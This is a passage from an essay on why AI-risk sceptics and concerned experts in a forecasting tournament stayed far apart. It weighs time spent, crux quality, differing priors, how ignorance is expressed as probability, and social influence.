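One possible reason is that people needed more time. After the earlier tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments before. That explanation fits the later disagreement poorly, because the sceptics did a median of 80 hours of work and both groups could summarise most of the other side's arguments afterwards. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list of its own best arguments, which was that survival requires many things to go right. Longer discussion might have helped there. But firm views seldom change quickly in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it surveyed described a change of belief after an adversarial collaboration, 24% described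 none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The cruxes may also have been poor. Participants saw no value in a question about published examples of instrumental convergence, but they valued the evaluators' question, which tests much the same idea. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought one version of the criteria was far harder to meet than the others. Answers also depended on effort. Asked what the risk would be if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the median concerned participant said 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after about an hour's. Better wording would help with these problems, but it wouldn't remove a limit set by arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%.

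Different starting assumptions explain more. Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and know each other's current ones. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that identical starting points are doubtful in practice. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was ten times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. A sceptic at 0.1% would rise to 1% and a concerned person at 20% would rise to 71%, leaving them 70 points apart even though they read the evidence the same way.

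Some of the gap may come from different ways of expressing ignorance as a probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Someone who counts only the known star puts the chance of rolling a star at one in six, while someone who counts every possible star puts it at four in six. A sceptic who reports only the risk that the evidence establishes and a worried person who includes the risk it leaves open could likewise agree about the evidence.

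Social influence is harder to rule out. If the five alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence rather than something to copy. That may be right, but people who want to agree with their friends would give the same answers.

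Another difficulty is that people may not know which steps their own views depend on. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely change their estimates, but several of them then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. The Institute has a written record of how each participant expected to respond to each event, so in 2030 it could ask the same people again and check whether they had predicted their own responses correctly.
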